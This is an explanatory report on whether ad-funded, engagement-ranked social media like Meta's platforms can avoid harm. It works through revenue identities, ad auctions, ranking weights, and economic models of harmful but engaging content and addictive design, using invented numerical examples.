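# Whether engagement-optimised, ad-funded social media can be made free of harmful effects

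## How an ad-funded platform earns money from attention

Social media platforms, the largest of which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, are websites and apps where people post and view text, pictures and video. They are free to join, and their owners earn most of their money from advertisements placed among the posts. The longer a platform holds people's attention, the more advertisements it can show them. Critics blame this arrangement for harms ranging from lost sleep to the spread of false news, but they disagree about whether the harm is inherent in the business or comes from design faults that a company could fix while still selling advertisements. Judging between these views requires understanding how the platforms make money.

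Users of an ad-funded platform give it their time and data but don't pay for it. Advertisers pay the platform, directly or through agencies. Some of that money goes to creators, the people who make popular posts and videos. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists incentive payments to creators "based on engagement" among its costs in its quarterly report to the American securities regulator (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). Engagement here means anything users do on a platform that the platform can count, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Creators paid this way want more engagement for much the same reason as the company does.

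Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, or 97.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The share was the same in the second quarter, for which Meta (2026) reported $59.36 billion in advertising revenue out of a total of $60.80 billion. The rest comes from sources such as paid business messages on WhatsApp, subscriptions, headsets and AI glasses.

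### One impression, from the opened app to the payment

The unit of sale is the impression, one showing of one advertisement to one user. When someone opens Instagram, the app fetches posts for their feed and leaves a gap for an advertisement. Meta fills the gap by holding a near-instant auction among advertisers who want to reach users like them. It runs billions of these auctions a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

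The highest bid need not win. An advertiser first tells Meta what result it wants (a view, a click, a purchase, the installation of an app) and, if it likes, the most it will pay for one. Many set no figure and leave the bidding to Meta's software, as Pubcast (2025), a podcast on Meta advertising, explains. Meta then estimates how likely this particular woman is to do what the advertiser wants. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the rule for the winner as the highest "total value":

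total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

In an invented example, a shoe shop bids $20 for a purchase, and Meta estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the woman will buy, so showing her the advertisement is worth 2 cents to the shop. A language-learning app bids only $3 for an installation, but she has been watching videos about Lisbon, and Meta estimates a 1 in 100 chance that she will install it, which makes showing her that advertisement worth 3 cents. If the allowance for quality adds half a cent for the shop and a fifth of a cent for the app, the totals are 2.5 and 3.2 cents. The app wins the advertising slot even though its bid is less than a sixth of the shop's.

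Meta bills some winning advertisers for each impression and others for each action, such as a click. An advertiser can also pay for something other than the result it wants. In an example from *Bidding overview*, Meta's guide for software developers, the advertiser aims for installations at $10 each, but Meta bills it for impressions. Meta steers the advertisement towards likely installers, so each installation usually costs about as much as the bid or less. Under that arrangement, Meta earns its money as soon as the advertisement appears on the woman's screen, even if she scrolls straight past it. If the advertiser had bought clicks, Meta would earn nothing until she clicked.

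The woman's interest in Lisbon kept her watching, which created the ad slot, and Meta also used that interest to identify which advertisers the slot would suit. Meta's targeting tools rely on data from its own apps and other companies' websites, so engagement can raise the price of later impressions.

### The revenue identity

Adding up all the impressions in a day gives an identity, a formula that is true by the definition of its terms:

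revenue = users × time per user × items seen per unit of time × ad load × price per impression

Ad load is the advertising share of what a user sees in the feed. Multiplying the first four factors gives the number of impressions.

In an invented example, a platform has 1 million daily users, who each spend 30 minutes a day on it and see 4 items a minute, for a total of 120 million items a day. If one item in ten is an advertisement (a later section gives measured ad loads), that makes 12 million ad impressions. At 1 cent each, the platform earns $120,000 a day, or 12 cents per user. For comparison, Meta reported revenue of $15.66 per daily user for the first three months of 2026, about 17 cents a day.

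Now raise each factor by a tenth, leaving the others alone.

| Factor raised | From | To | Daily revenue | Control by the platform's own designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.1 million | $132,000 | Partial: they can make joining and inviting easier, but people have to want to come |
| Time per user | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | $132,000 | Strong: ranking, endless feeds, autoplay, notifications |
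| Items per minute | 4 | 4.4 | $132,000 | Strong: length of items, layout of the screen |
| Ad load | 10% | 11% | $132,000 | Complete: the company sets it |
| Price per impression | 1 cent | 1.1 cents | $132,000 | Indirect: advertisers bid, but better targeting makes them bid more |

In this calculation, each of the five increases has the same effect on revenue. A company that managed all five at once would earn about $193,000, or 61% more, because the gains multiply.

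The factors affect one another. Users dislike advertisements, so raising ad load can reduce the time they spend on the platform. This limits the gain from what seems the easiest factor to raise, since the platform can simply decide to show more advertisements. If the platform goes from 10 advertisements per 100 items to 12, and users respond by staying 24 minutes instead of 30, revenue falls to $115,200. The change raises revenue only if they stay for more than 25 minutes. A larger supply of advertisements also holds down their price. Meta's average price per advertisement rose 12% in the first quarter of 2026, but the company told investors that it would have risen further without the growth in impressions, especially in countries and products that earn less.

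Some minutes of use earn a platform more than others. Meta earns less from Reels, its short videos, than from the ordinary feed, and it warns investors that revenue may suffer if users move from the feed to Reels. It has made little from private messaging. A designer who cared only about this quarter's revenue would therefore try to increase time spent where advertisements are frequent and expensive, rather than total time.

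Meta's published figures allow a rough check on which factors have been growing. In the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes reported, impressions rose 10% on the year before and the average price rose 14%. Together these imply revenue growth of about 25%, which matches the reported 26% allowing for rounding. More than half of the growth came from price, which can rise without anyone spending more time on the app. In the second quarter, impressions grew by 14% and the number of daily users by 3%, so each user saw roughly 11% more advertisements. Longer use, faster scrolling or more frequent advertisements could account for that, but Meta does not publish the split. For the first quarter, when impressions rose 19%, it credited more users, more engagement and more frequent advertisements, without saying how much each contributed.

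An ad-funded company gains when people stay longer, as long as nothing else in the identity falls, but the identity alone does not prove that the company must push them to stay. Meta's quarterly report lists "decreases in user engagement, including time spent" first among the risks to its advertising revenue. This is only weak evidence that Meta considers engagement important to that revenue, because companies' lawyers put nearly every conceivable risk on such lists, and Meta's includes wars and tariffs.

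### Scarce attention and the ranking of posts

Unlike the other factors, time per user has a ceiling, because a company can store another billion videos but cannot lengthen anyone's day. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the general point in a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay's best-known line: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Information uses up its recipients' attention, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. Simon complained that designers kept building systems to deliver more information when people needed systems to filter out what did not matter.

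A social media feed is a filter of that sort. On any given morning there are far more posts that the woman at the bus stop could see than she has time for, and something has to choose. Simon's argument explains why a filter is useful, but it leaves open whose purposes the filter should serve, and here the party that builds it sells the attention it directs. (Scarcity also does not settle whether one app's gain must be another's loss, since extra minutes could come out of television or sleep. That question has its own section.)

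The common method is engagement-based ranking, which means ordering a feed by how likely each item is to produce engagement from this user. Software trained on what people did in the past predicts, for every candidate post, the probability that she will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The company gives each action a weight, and the score of a post is the weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability

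Σ means to add up the products for all the actions. Suppose a like has weight 1, a comment 5 and a share 10, and there are three posts to rank. The weights and the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angry claim about a politician | 10% | 12% | 5% | 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.20 |
| A friend's holiday photograph | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
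| A clear guide to a new tax rule | 12% | 2% | 3% | 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.52 |

The angry claim goes to the top, although the photograph is three times as likely to earn a like, because comments and shares carry large weights and the claim attracts both. A furious comment adds as much to the score as a grateful one, so this can happen without anyone at the company favouring anger.

The order depends heavily on the weights, which people choose. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 1 and of a share to 2, the photograph leads with 0.36, ahead of the angry claim at 0.32 and the tax guide at 0.20. The sum can also include non-engagement signals, which are evidence of an item's value other than engagement, such as a survey answer or a quality rating. Suppose the software predicts a 70% chance that the woman would call the tax guide worth her time, compared with 60% for the photograph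 and 20% for the angry claim. With the original weights, and a weight of 2 on that answer, the guide scores 1.92, the photograph 1.80 and the claim 1.60, which reverses the original order. All three feeds have room for the same number of advertisements, but they would differ in how long the woman stays and how often she comes back. A company would need to know the size of that difference before it changed its weights.

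Some posts, called "harmful but engaging content" in the following sections, increase the time a user spends on the platform but lower that user's well-being. The interests of user and platform conflict most clearly over such content, and a ranking based only on engagement cannot distinguish it from content that people watch for a long time because they love it.

Ranking determines what a user sees next, and two other features keep content coming until she decides to stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts as she nears the bottom of the feed, so she never reaches a last page where she might put the phone away. Autoplay starts videos without her asking for them. In terms of the identity, infinite scroll affects time per user, while autoplay can raise both time per user and the number of items seen. Push notifications, messages that an app sends to a phone's screen when the app is not in use,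 affect return visits.

Owners also have a stake in these choices. Meta is publicly traded, so anyone can buy and sell its shares, which are listed on Nasdaq. Publicly traded companies in the United States must publish their results every quarter, and investors price the shares by the profits they expect, so a lasting fall in time per user becomes visible to them if it reduces revenue. Investors react quickly and not always consistently. Meta's shares rose by more than 5% on the evening of its results in October 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), then fell by 5.4% during the next day's trading. A later section considers how far such pressure constrains managers.

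### What people mean by harm, and by its absence

Critics accuse the platforms of several kinds of harm. One is compulsive use, where people open the apps more often and stay longer than they want to. This is partly why users lose sleep, since some of the extra use comes at night. Another is lower well-being, where users become more anxious, depressed or dissatisfied with their lives. This could happen even to people who spend modest amounts of time on the platforms. A third is hostile or false content, which also harms people who have never opened the app, such as the target of a rumour or the citizens of a country whose politics have turned nastier.

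These are allegations, which later sections test, but they have already been expensive. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement over teenagers' mental health with 52 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, and it set aside $9.89 billion for it in the third quarter. The payments could reach about $18.6 billion, and Gerut reports that they will be spread over the next decade and depend partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. The size of the settlement is weak evidence of how much harm the apps do, because a company may settle to avoid an unpredictable jury.

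Much of the argument about whether a platform could be "free of harmful effects" goes wrong because people use the phrase in different senses. At least three are in play:

1. The strict reading: the platform does no harm to anyone.
2. The comparative reading: the platform does no harm beyond what the same service would do without advertising or engagement-based ranking.
3. The net-benefit reading: the platform's benefits clearly exceed its harms.

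A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users, 50 of whom sleep badly because of it. If the same service ran without advertising and showed posts in chronological order, 30 would still sleep badly, perhaps because their friends chat late at night. On the strict reading, both versions fail. On the comparative reading, the harm to be explained is the 20 additional bad sleepers, so a redesign that cut the number to 30 while keeping the advertisements would succeed completely. On the net-benefit reading, the platform would pass without any redesign if the benefits to all 1,000 users outweighed the poor sleep of the 50.

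Hardly anything that billions of people use could meet the strict reading. Meta's apps have about 3.6 billion daily users, so a harm that affected one user in ten thousand would affect 360,000 people. Telephones and bicycles also fail this standard. If the strict reading were right, the answer to the report's question would be no, and we would learn nothing about advertising from it.

The comparative reading matters most for a claim about the business model, because saying that advertising makes harm unavoidable implies that some harm would disappear without it. This reading is hard to apply because it requires a comparison with a kind of service that mostly does not exist. It also groups advertising with engagement ranking, although a platform can sell advertisements beside a chronological feed and a subscription platform can rank posts for engagement. Evidence that ranking causes harm is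 therefore not necessarily evidence that advertising does.

The net-benefit reading is closer to how people judge cars or alcohol, but the benefits and harms are hard to add up. Economists can estimate consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it, but a person may place a high value on an app she wishes she could stop using. A large average gain can also coexist with severe harm to a few people, and reasonable people disagree about how much enjoyment would make up for one case of serious depression. Harm to people who do not use the platform must also be counted, although no survey of users will capture it.

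The readings need different evidence. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay. The result is evidence about net benefit, at least for the users themselves, but it does not show how the same platform would affect people under another business model. An experiment that gives one group of users a different ranking is closer to testing the comparative reading, but it tests only the ranking half, because everyone is still on a platform that sells advertisements.

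## The case that advertising makes the harm unavoidable

Several of the people who argue that advertising makes harm inevitable once worked for the companies they criticise. Tristan Harris, the best known of them, joined Google when it bought his company in 2011 and became a design ethicist there, thinking about how its products should influence people. He told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed, because "companies don't have the right incentive to change." By then he had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. The center's *The Issues* quotes the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome."

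Harris argues that companies enter a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", appealing to ever more basic impulses, because "there's only so much attention and the advertising business model always wants more". He says they began with infinite scroll and feeds that refresh when the user pulls them down, like the lever of a slot machine. When that was no longer enough, they added follower counts and likes, which made people crave attention from one another. Then they competed on software that picks the video most likely to keep each viewer watching.

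In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the Columbia law professor Tim Wu traces the trade in attention back to the nineteenth century, when Benjamin Day found that he could get rich by selling newspapers for a penny and selling his readers' attention to advertisers. In a passage that e-flux quotes, Wu writes that "under competition, the race will naturally run to the bottom", towards whatever is most garish and lurid. In Columbia Law School's interview *Paying (for) Attention*, he said only that the race "usually" goes that way, at least for short-term attention. His example was *Nightline*, an American news programme that he thought had gone from respectable to tabloid. But *Nightline* sold advertising in its respectable years too, so on Wu's account competition must have caused part of the decline.

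Their remedies differ. Wu says in Shorenstein Center's *Tim Wu* that people should "suck it up and pay for more stuff". James Williams, another former Google employee, begins his list of remedies in the book chapter *Marginal People on Marginal Time* with rethinking what advertising is for. But the critics share an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An ad-funded platform's revenue grows with the attention it holds.
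2. People have a limited amount of attention, so platforms fight over it.
3. The design that wins the fight is the one that maximises engagement.
4. Some of what engages people also harms them.
5. A company answerable to shareholders cannot give up the engagement that the harmful part brings in.

Therefore, an ad-funded platform with shareholders will keep harming people, whatever its staff intend. A speaker in STVP's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2024), a talk to would-be entrepreneurs at Stanford, illustrated the last premise with Facebook, whose share price depends on advertising "no matter what good they want to do in the world".

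Harris sometimes goes further. *Ex-Google employee* (Fox Business) reported that he told another Senate committee in 2021 that the companies' business model is "to create a society that is addicted, outraged, polarized". That makes harm sound like the companies' goal. The numbered argument is more modest and more plausible, because it treats harm as a by-product that nobody at the company has to want.

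Harris claims that the harm will last as long as the business model does, but he told the senators that he believed all of it could be fixed "with changes in incentives". In *Responses to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable John Thune to Tristan Harris*, he called the harms "intrinsic to their business model" and proposed holding platforms to fiduciary law, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer or doctor owes a client. He added that this would make the advertising model illegal.

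### Which premises are logic and which are fact

Ad revenue equals the time users spend multiplied by the number of ads shown per hour and the price per ad, so more attention brings in more revenue as long as ad load and prices don't fall. Whether they do is an empirical question. Prices could fall, for example, because advertisers may pay less to appear beside hostile arguments.

People's attention is limited, but whether platforms take it from one another is an empirical question. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) explain why this matters in *Addictive Platforms*, using a model in which each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is worth less to join but harder to put down. If a user has no attention to spare, a more addictive app can't increase her total time on apps and can only take minutes from rivals. Every company has a reason to try, so competition makes the services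 worse. If she does have time to spare, competition makes them better, because a lone platform can be quite addictive and still keep her, whereas a platform with rivals has to give her a reason to join. Whether competition for attention harms people therefore depends on how scarce their time is, and a later section covers the evidence.

The claim that the winning design maximises engagement is true almost by definition if "winning" means holding attention. If it means making money, the claim is only roughly true, because time spent on some formats, such as Reels, earns less than time spent on others. A design that maximises time spent this month may also reduce it over five years.

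Reasoning about incentives can't establish that some engaging content is harmful, so this premise needs evidence. Harris gave the senators examples, such as YouTube recommending anorexia videos to girls who had watched videos about diets. An experiment provides better evidence for the part of the premise about engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues report hiding toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, Jiménez Durán's 2025 article in ProMarket, explains that 742 people installed a browser extension for the experiment. Those who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. This shows that rude and hostile content engages people, but not how much it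 harms them.

The premise about shareholders is a matter of law and finance, which also has its own section. Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that the harm is unavoidable, because none of them is quantified. A company that would lose 0.1% of its revenue by removing the harmful part could do so far more easily than one that would lose 20%.

### Why a company would choose the worse feed

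There is something puzzling about harmful but engaging content. If a feed is worse for people, why do they spend longer on it? Three of the economists behind the toxicity experiment built a model to answer this question: Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*. Its user decides how long to stay by maximising

u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q

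Here *q* is the time the user spends on content, *h* is the share of that content that is harmful, and *u* is the value she gets from the content. Each minute of content comes with *a* minutes of advertising, so it takes 1 + *a* minutes of her time, and *w* is the value to her of a minute spent elsewhere.

Harmful content lowers u, but it may also raise the value of spending one more minute on the platform, in which case economists call it complementary to time spent. For example, a woman may wish that her cousins had never started quarrelling under a wedding photograph, yet stay on the platform longer to find out who wins.

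When a platform adds harmful content, its total engagement changes as follows:

change in total time = extra minutes from users who stay − minutes lost with users who leave

If harmful content adds more minutes of use than it loses, and advertisers don't pay much less as a result, an ad-funded platform profits from it. A monopolist would profit too, so the argument doesn't depend on competition for attention, though competition may make matters worse.

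A subscription platform in the same model shows no harmful content, because such content lowers what people will pay for access. That price depends on how much a person's whole time on the platform is worth to her. An ad-funded platform instead earns money for each minute of use, so it earns most where people most want to keep going.

In an invented example, a platform can show a user one of two feeds. Each day, the clean feed holds her for 60 minutes and is worth 40 cents to her, while the harsher one holds her for 75 minutes and is worth 25 cents. The platform earns half a cent a minute from advertising.

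| | Clean feed | Harsher feed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 60 | 75 |
| Worth to the user | 40 cents | 25 cents |
| Advertising revenue | 30 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Highest fee she would pay if she judges correctly | 40 cents | 25 cents |
| Highest fee she would pay if she thinks the harsher feed is worth 45 cents | 40 cents | 45 cents |

The ad-funded company picks the harsher feed and earns 7.5 cents more. The subscription company picks the clean one and earns 15 cents more.

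The user in this example is behaving sensibly. Suppose her first minute on the clean feed is worth 1.33 cents to her, net of what else she could do with the time, and each later minute is worth slightly less than the one before, until the value reaches zero at the 60th minute and she stops. Her minutes are worth 40 cents in total. On the harsher feed, the first minute is worth 1.67 cents and the value falls at the same rate, so she stops at the 75th minute, with a total of 62.5 cents. But the harsher feed also upsets her, a harm equivalent to losing 37.5 cents, which leaves her with 25 cents. The harm is the same however long she stays, so closing the app early wouldn't help once she is upset.

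Her loss of 15 cents is twice the company's gain. Both would be better off if she paid the company 10 cents to switch to the clean feed, but a free service gives her no way to make that offer. The company would also choose the clean feed if advertisers paid less than 0.4 cents a minute to appear on the harsher one, because it would then earn under 30 cents from the harsher feed.

Subscriptions can also get rid of harmful content without making users better off. In the example, a subscription company that charges the full 40 cents leaves the user with nothing, while the harsher feed is free and leaves her 25 cents better off. Ichihashi and Kim found something similar. In their model, platforms funded only by prices choose not to be addictive at all, yet users can still be better off with platforms funded by attention. Someone who refuses to join one addictive platform gets a lot out of the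 extra time she spends on the others, so each platform has to offer her more to get her to join.

### Users who misjudge, and users who need one another

Now suppose the user wrongly thinks the harsher feed is worth 45 cents. The subscription company can charge her 45 cents for it but only 40 for the clean feed, so it too chooses the harsher feed. She ends up 20 cents worse off than if she had never joined, whereas with advertising she would have had the same feed free. The company will choose the harsher feed whenever she overvalues it by more than 15 cents.

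This is a particular problem for Harris. He describes people who open YouTube for one video and "wake up from a trance" two hours later, and he compares using it to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. If companies can manipulate people that easily, they could presumably also manipulate them into paying for a subscription. So the more helpless users are, the weaker the case for blaming advertising rather than the profit motive in general.

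One reply is that people decide on impulse whether to watch the next video, but may decide whether to renew a subscription calmly, after looking at what they spend. Ichihashi and Kim suggest reading their model this way, with a far-sighted self who chooses which platforms to join and a short-sighted self who then uses them. Such a person overuses the platforms she joins, but she knows in advance that she will, so she won't pay much for them. The case against advertising therefore depends on people making better judgements about a service when they decide whether to pay for it than when they use it.

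The other condition is the absence of network effects, meaning that a platform is worth more to each user when others use it more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski state their result about subscriptions only for platforms without these effects. In an online appendix, they include network effects and find that a subscription platform may then show harmful content. This can be profitable if the content raises everyone's total engagement and the platform has many subscribers who don't react much to the fee.

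The earlier example of the user who judges correctly shows how. On the harsher feed, everyone else also stays 15 minutes longer, posting and replying. If each of those extra minutes makes the platform worth 1.2 cents more to her, the harsher feed gains 18 cents and is now worth 43 cents. That is more than the milder feed's 40 cents, so the subscription company switches. With these numbers, the harsher feed is no longer harmful on the whole, since she prefers it. Its content still makes her worse off, but the company of other people makes up for it.

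This is a large exception, because social networks have network effects almost by definition. The contrast between advertising and subscriptions is clearest for services such as video libraries, where it matters little to one viewer how long others watch, and least certain for the platforms Harris and Wu have in mind.

### Harm from the advertisements themselves

In the arguments so far, advertisements do harm only by giving the company a reason to show bad content. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) describes how advertisements can do harm even if nothing else in the feed is harmful. In its model, everyone who joins the platform spends the same fixed time on it, and the company chooses how much of that time to fill with advertisements for a product that suits some users and not others.

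An advertisement gives each user a good or bad hint about whether the product suits her. In one illustration, the product suits half of users. A good hint goes to 70% of those users and, misleadingly, to 30% of the rest. A sophisticated user knows this, so she puts the chance that the product suits her at 70% after a good hint and 30% after a bad one, which averages out at the 50% she started with. A naive user thinks good hints are never misleading, so a good hint makes her certain that the product suits her, and after a bad one she still gives it a 23% chance. Her average is about 62%, so advertising makes naive users as a group too keen to buy.

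The seller responds by raising the product's price, and the platform collects the extra profit by charging for the advertisements. Sophisticated users bring in no such profit, because their average demand hasn't changed. So if misleading hints are common enough, the platform profits most by adding advertisements until naive users are only just willing to join. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform had never existed, because naive users buy things that don't suit them and sophisticated users pay the higher price even if they never open the app.

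If misleading hints are rare, the platform prefers a subscription, but it sets the fee so high that users are exactly as well off as they would be without the platform. Letting the company offer a paid plan and an advertising plan side by side makes things worse. When it has to choose one, the risk of losing sophisticated users can deter it from targeting naive ones, but with two plans it can keep the sophisticated users and still target the naive ones. In their October 2025 revision, Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms only partly protects users, because naive users overvalue the advertisements and so tolerate more of them.

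This is a strong result about advertising, but it supports a different conclusion than the critics draw. The model fixes the time people spend on the platform, so it can't represent compulsive use or competition for attention. It also assumes that advertisements make some people too optimistic, and the size of the harm depends on how many people are affected and how overoptimistic they become. A regulator who accepted the result would worry first about misleading advertisements and could leave infinite scroll unregulated.

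### Theory from 2026

Two models published in autumn 2026 complicate the idea that more profitable advertising means worse content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) begins with a platform that knows each viewer's tastes completely, so it can show her the most advertisements she will tolerate without leaving. She will tolerate more of them if her feed is better, so the platform wants to give her the best feed it can.

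In the example of the two feeds, suppose that the company can add advertisements until the user is indifferent between staying and leaving, that each extra cent of revenue causes her one cent's worth of annoyance, and that she can't respond by cutting her visit short. The clean feed then earns 70 cents, which is the original 30 plus the 40 cents of value she would otherwise have kept. The harsher feed earns 62.5 cents, or 37.5 plus 25. Advertising now favours the clean feed because it works like an entry fee, letting the company collect all the value she would have kept.

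Real companies don't know their users that well, and users do cut their visits short. Chen and colleagues show that once viewers' tastes are partly private, the company's interests and the viewers' diverge again. They also find that the platform sends people some content that isn't worth their attention, because creators work harder when they have an audience. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform sends less of this content to viewers who have no interest in the subject and pays creators in cash instead, which in this respect makes the feed more relevant.

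Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, are more pessimistic about platforms that both sell access and show advertisements. When advertising becomes more profitable, such a platform opens more of its content to people who pay little or nothing, to show them advertisements. But good free content makes everyone else less willing to pay for the better plan, so the platform invests less in quality.

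Neither model includes content that people regret but can't stop consuming, so neither overturns the 2024 result. They do show that one can't deduce advertising's effect on content from the business model alone, because the effect depends on what the company knows, what else it sells and how users respond.

### Whether harmed users leave

One objection is that a company that harms its users will lose them, just as a restaurant that makes its customers ill doesn't stay open for long.

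The company earns a quarter more per user from the harsher of the two feeds. If it starts with 1,000 users, it can lose up to 200 of them before the clean feed would have earned more. Users may also leave slowly. If the harsher feed drives away 5% of the remaining users every year, while the clean one would have kept them all, the harsher feed still earns more in each of the first five years, and its total earnings stay ahead for ten. A patient owner might care that the total falls behind in the eleventh year, but a manager who watches this week's minutes of use would see only a success.

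The user has reason to stay because the harsher feed is still worth 25 cents to her, though the clean one is worth more. On the comparative reading of harm, the business model harms her even though she is reasonable to keep using the platform. The restaurant comparison fails here because people who leave a restaurant can usually find a better one nearby, but whether users have a better platform to go to depends on competition.

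*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) shows where the objection holds and where it fails. In its model, some users are aware of the harm and others are naive. Naive users may notice only the immediate pleasures and overlook gradual damage to their mood or friendships, or they may think that the harm happens to other people. A platform without rivals has two sensible options. It can make the feed as harmful as possible and keep only the naive users, or it can limit the harm to the most that aware users will accept without leaving.

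Suppose the harshest feed earns 50 cents per user, and the harshest feed that aware users will accept earns 40 cents. If 300 of 1,000 users are aware, the harshest feed would drive them away and earn $350 from the other 700. The milder feed would earn $400 from all 1,000, so the company chooses it. If only 100 users were aware, the harshest feed would earn $450, and the company would choose it despite losing them. In this example, the company chooses the milder feed only if more than 20% of users are aware.

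The threat of leaving therefore restrains the company and protects naive users as well as aware ones, but only partly. The company has no reason to make the feed any better than it must to keep aware users from quitting, so everyone gets next to nothing out of the service. Actual departures can make the feed worse, because the people most likely to leave are the aware users who were keeping it tolerable. If 250 of the 300 aware users deleted their accounts, the company would have 750 users left, only 50 of them aware. It would then earn $350 from the extreme and $300 from restraint. Banchio and colleagues find that a rival platform can set off the same process by drawing aware users away.

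Their sharp dividing line comes partly from sorting users into two types. In the model of Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, by contrast, people differ by degrees in how much they like the platform, so every small increase in harmful content makes some of them quit. If enough people are close to quitting, a feed without harmful content can be the most profitable one, even with advertising. A company could measure how many people are close to quitting, but the number can't be derived from theory.

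Network effects also keep people on a platform. A teenager who dislikes an app may stay because her classmates use it and being left out would be worse. Banchio and colleagues point to evidence that people suffer from not taking part when others do. The company can therefore make the feed worse without losing her, until using the app feels about as bad as being left out.

Finally, Harris also worries about harm to people who don't use the platforms and so can't escape it by leaving. He reminded the senators that people who avoid the platforms still send their children to school with children whose parents believe anti-vaccine claims they read there. When a non-user catches measles this way, the company loses no usage time or advertising revenue.

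## The case that better design can remove the harm while advertising stays

Some people who build and study social media feeds accept that feeds do harm, but blame how companies measure success rather than the advertising. Companies usually judge a change by its effect on clicks and time spent over a week or two. A feed full of quarrels may pass that test and still drive people away within a year. People should keep returning to a feed that gives them what they value on reflection, and they see advertisements on every visit. If that is right, a company could remove the harmful part of its feed and earn as much as before, or more.

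Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, make the most practical version of this case. After spending a day with people from seven large platforms and several universities, they concluded that non-engagement signals had "much unrealized potential" to help both the companies and society. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, argue that critics who say a recommender system (the software that picks and orders posts) shouldn't maximise engagement leave open what it should maximise instead. A rule against false news, for example, doesn't settle which true stories to show. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, argued in ProMarket in 2025 that designs serving both engagement and users already exist, and that dominant companies ignore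 them because they face too little competition. Cooper and Arnao don't expect the market to solve this by itself.

### Why a longer visit can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company could misjudge what its users want even if it only wanted to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which by watching.

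In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user sees one item after another and has an impulsive side and a reflective side, with different preferences. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive side and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average, and after each one she stays interested with probability *q*. For every item she views, she also gives up *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app, knowing how her impulsive side will behave, and they treat the reflective side's preferences as what she really wants.

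Her visit has two stretches. She is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but for another p/(1 − p) items she keeps going anyway, paying *W* each time and getting nothing for it. This gives

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows the results when *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, both invented values.

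| Feed | p | q | Items seen | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

She views 14 items on two of these feeds. One is worth 7 to her and the other 1, but the company's records of the two visits look the same. If a designer kept raising the moreishness, engagement would climb from 10 items to 15 and then collapse because the user had quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the most engaging feed always leaves the user with no value.

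Moreish content isn't always bad, since things that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable. If *v* rises along with *p*, some moreishness can be best for her. A feed can also waste her time without compulsion, for example by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

A company can't tell these cases apart by the length of visits alone. It can ask people how they feel about a visit and check whether long visits satisfy them more than short ones. It can count visitors as well as minutes, because longer visits by fewer people are a bad sign. It can also put a suggested break in the feed. Users who are still interested will scroll past it, but those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so if many do, that suggests the content is moreish. Finally, it can test the effect of autoplay. If switching it on raises the viewing of celebrity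 gossip far more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

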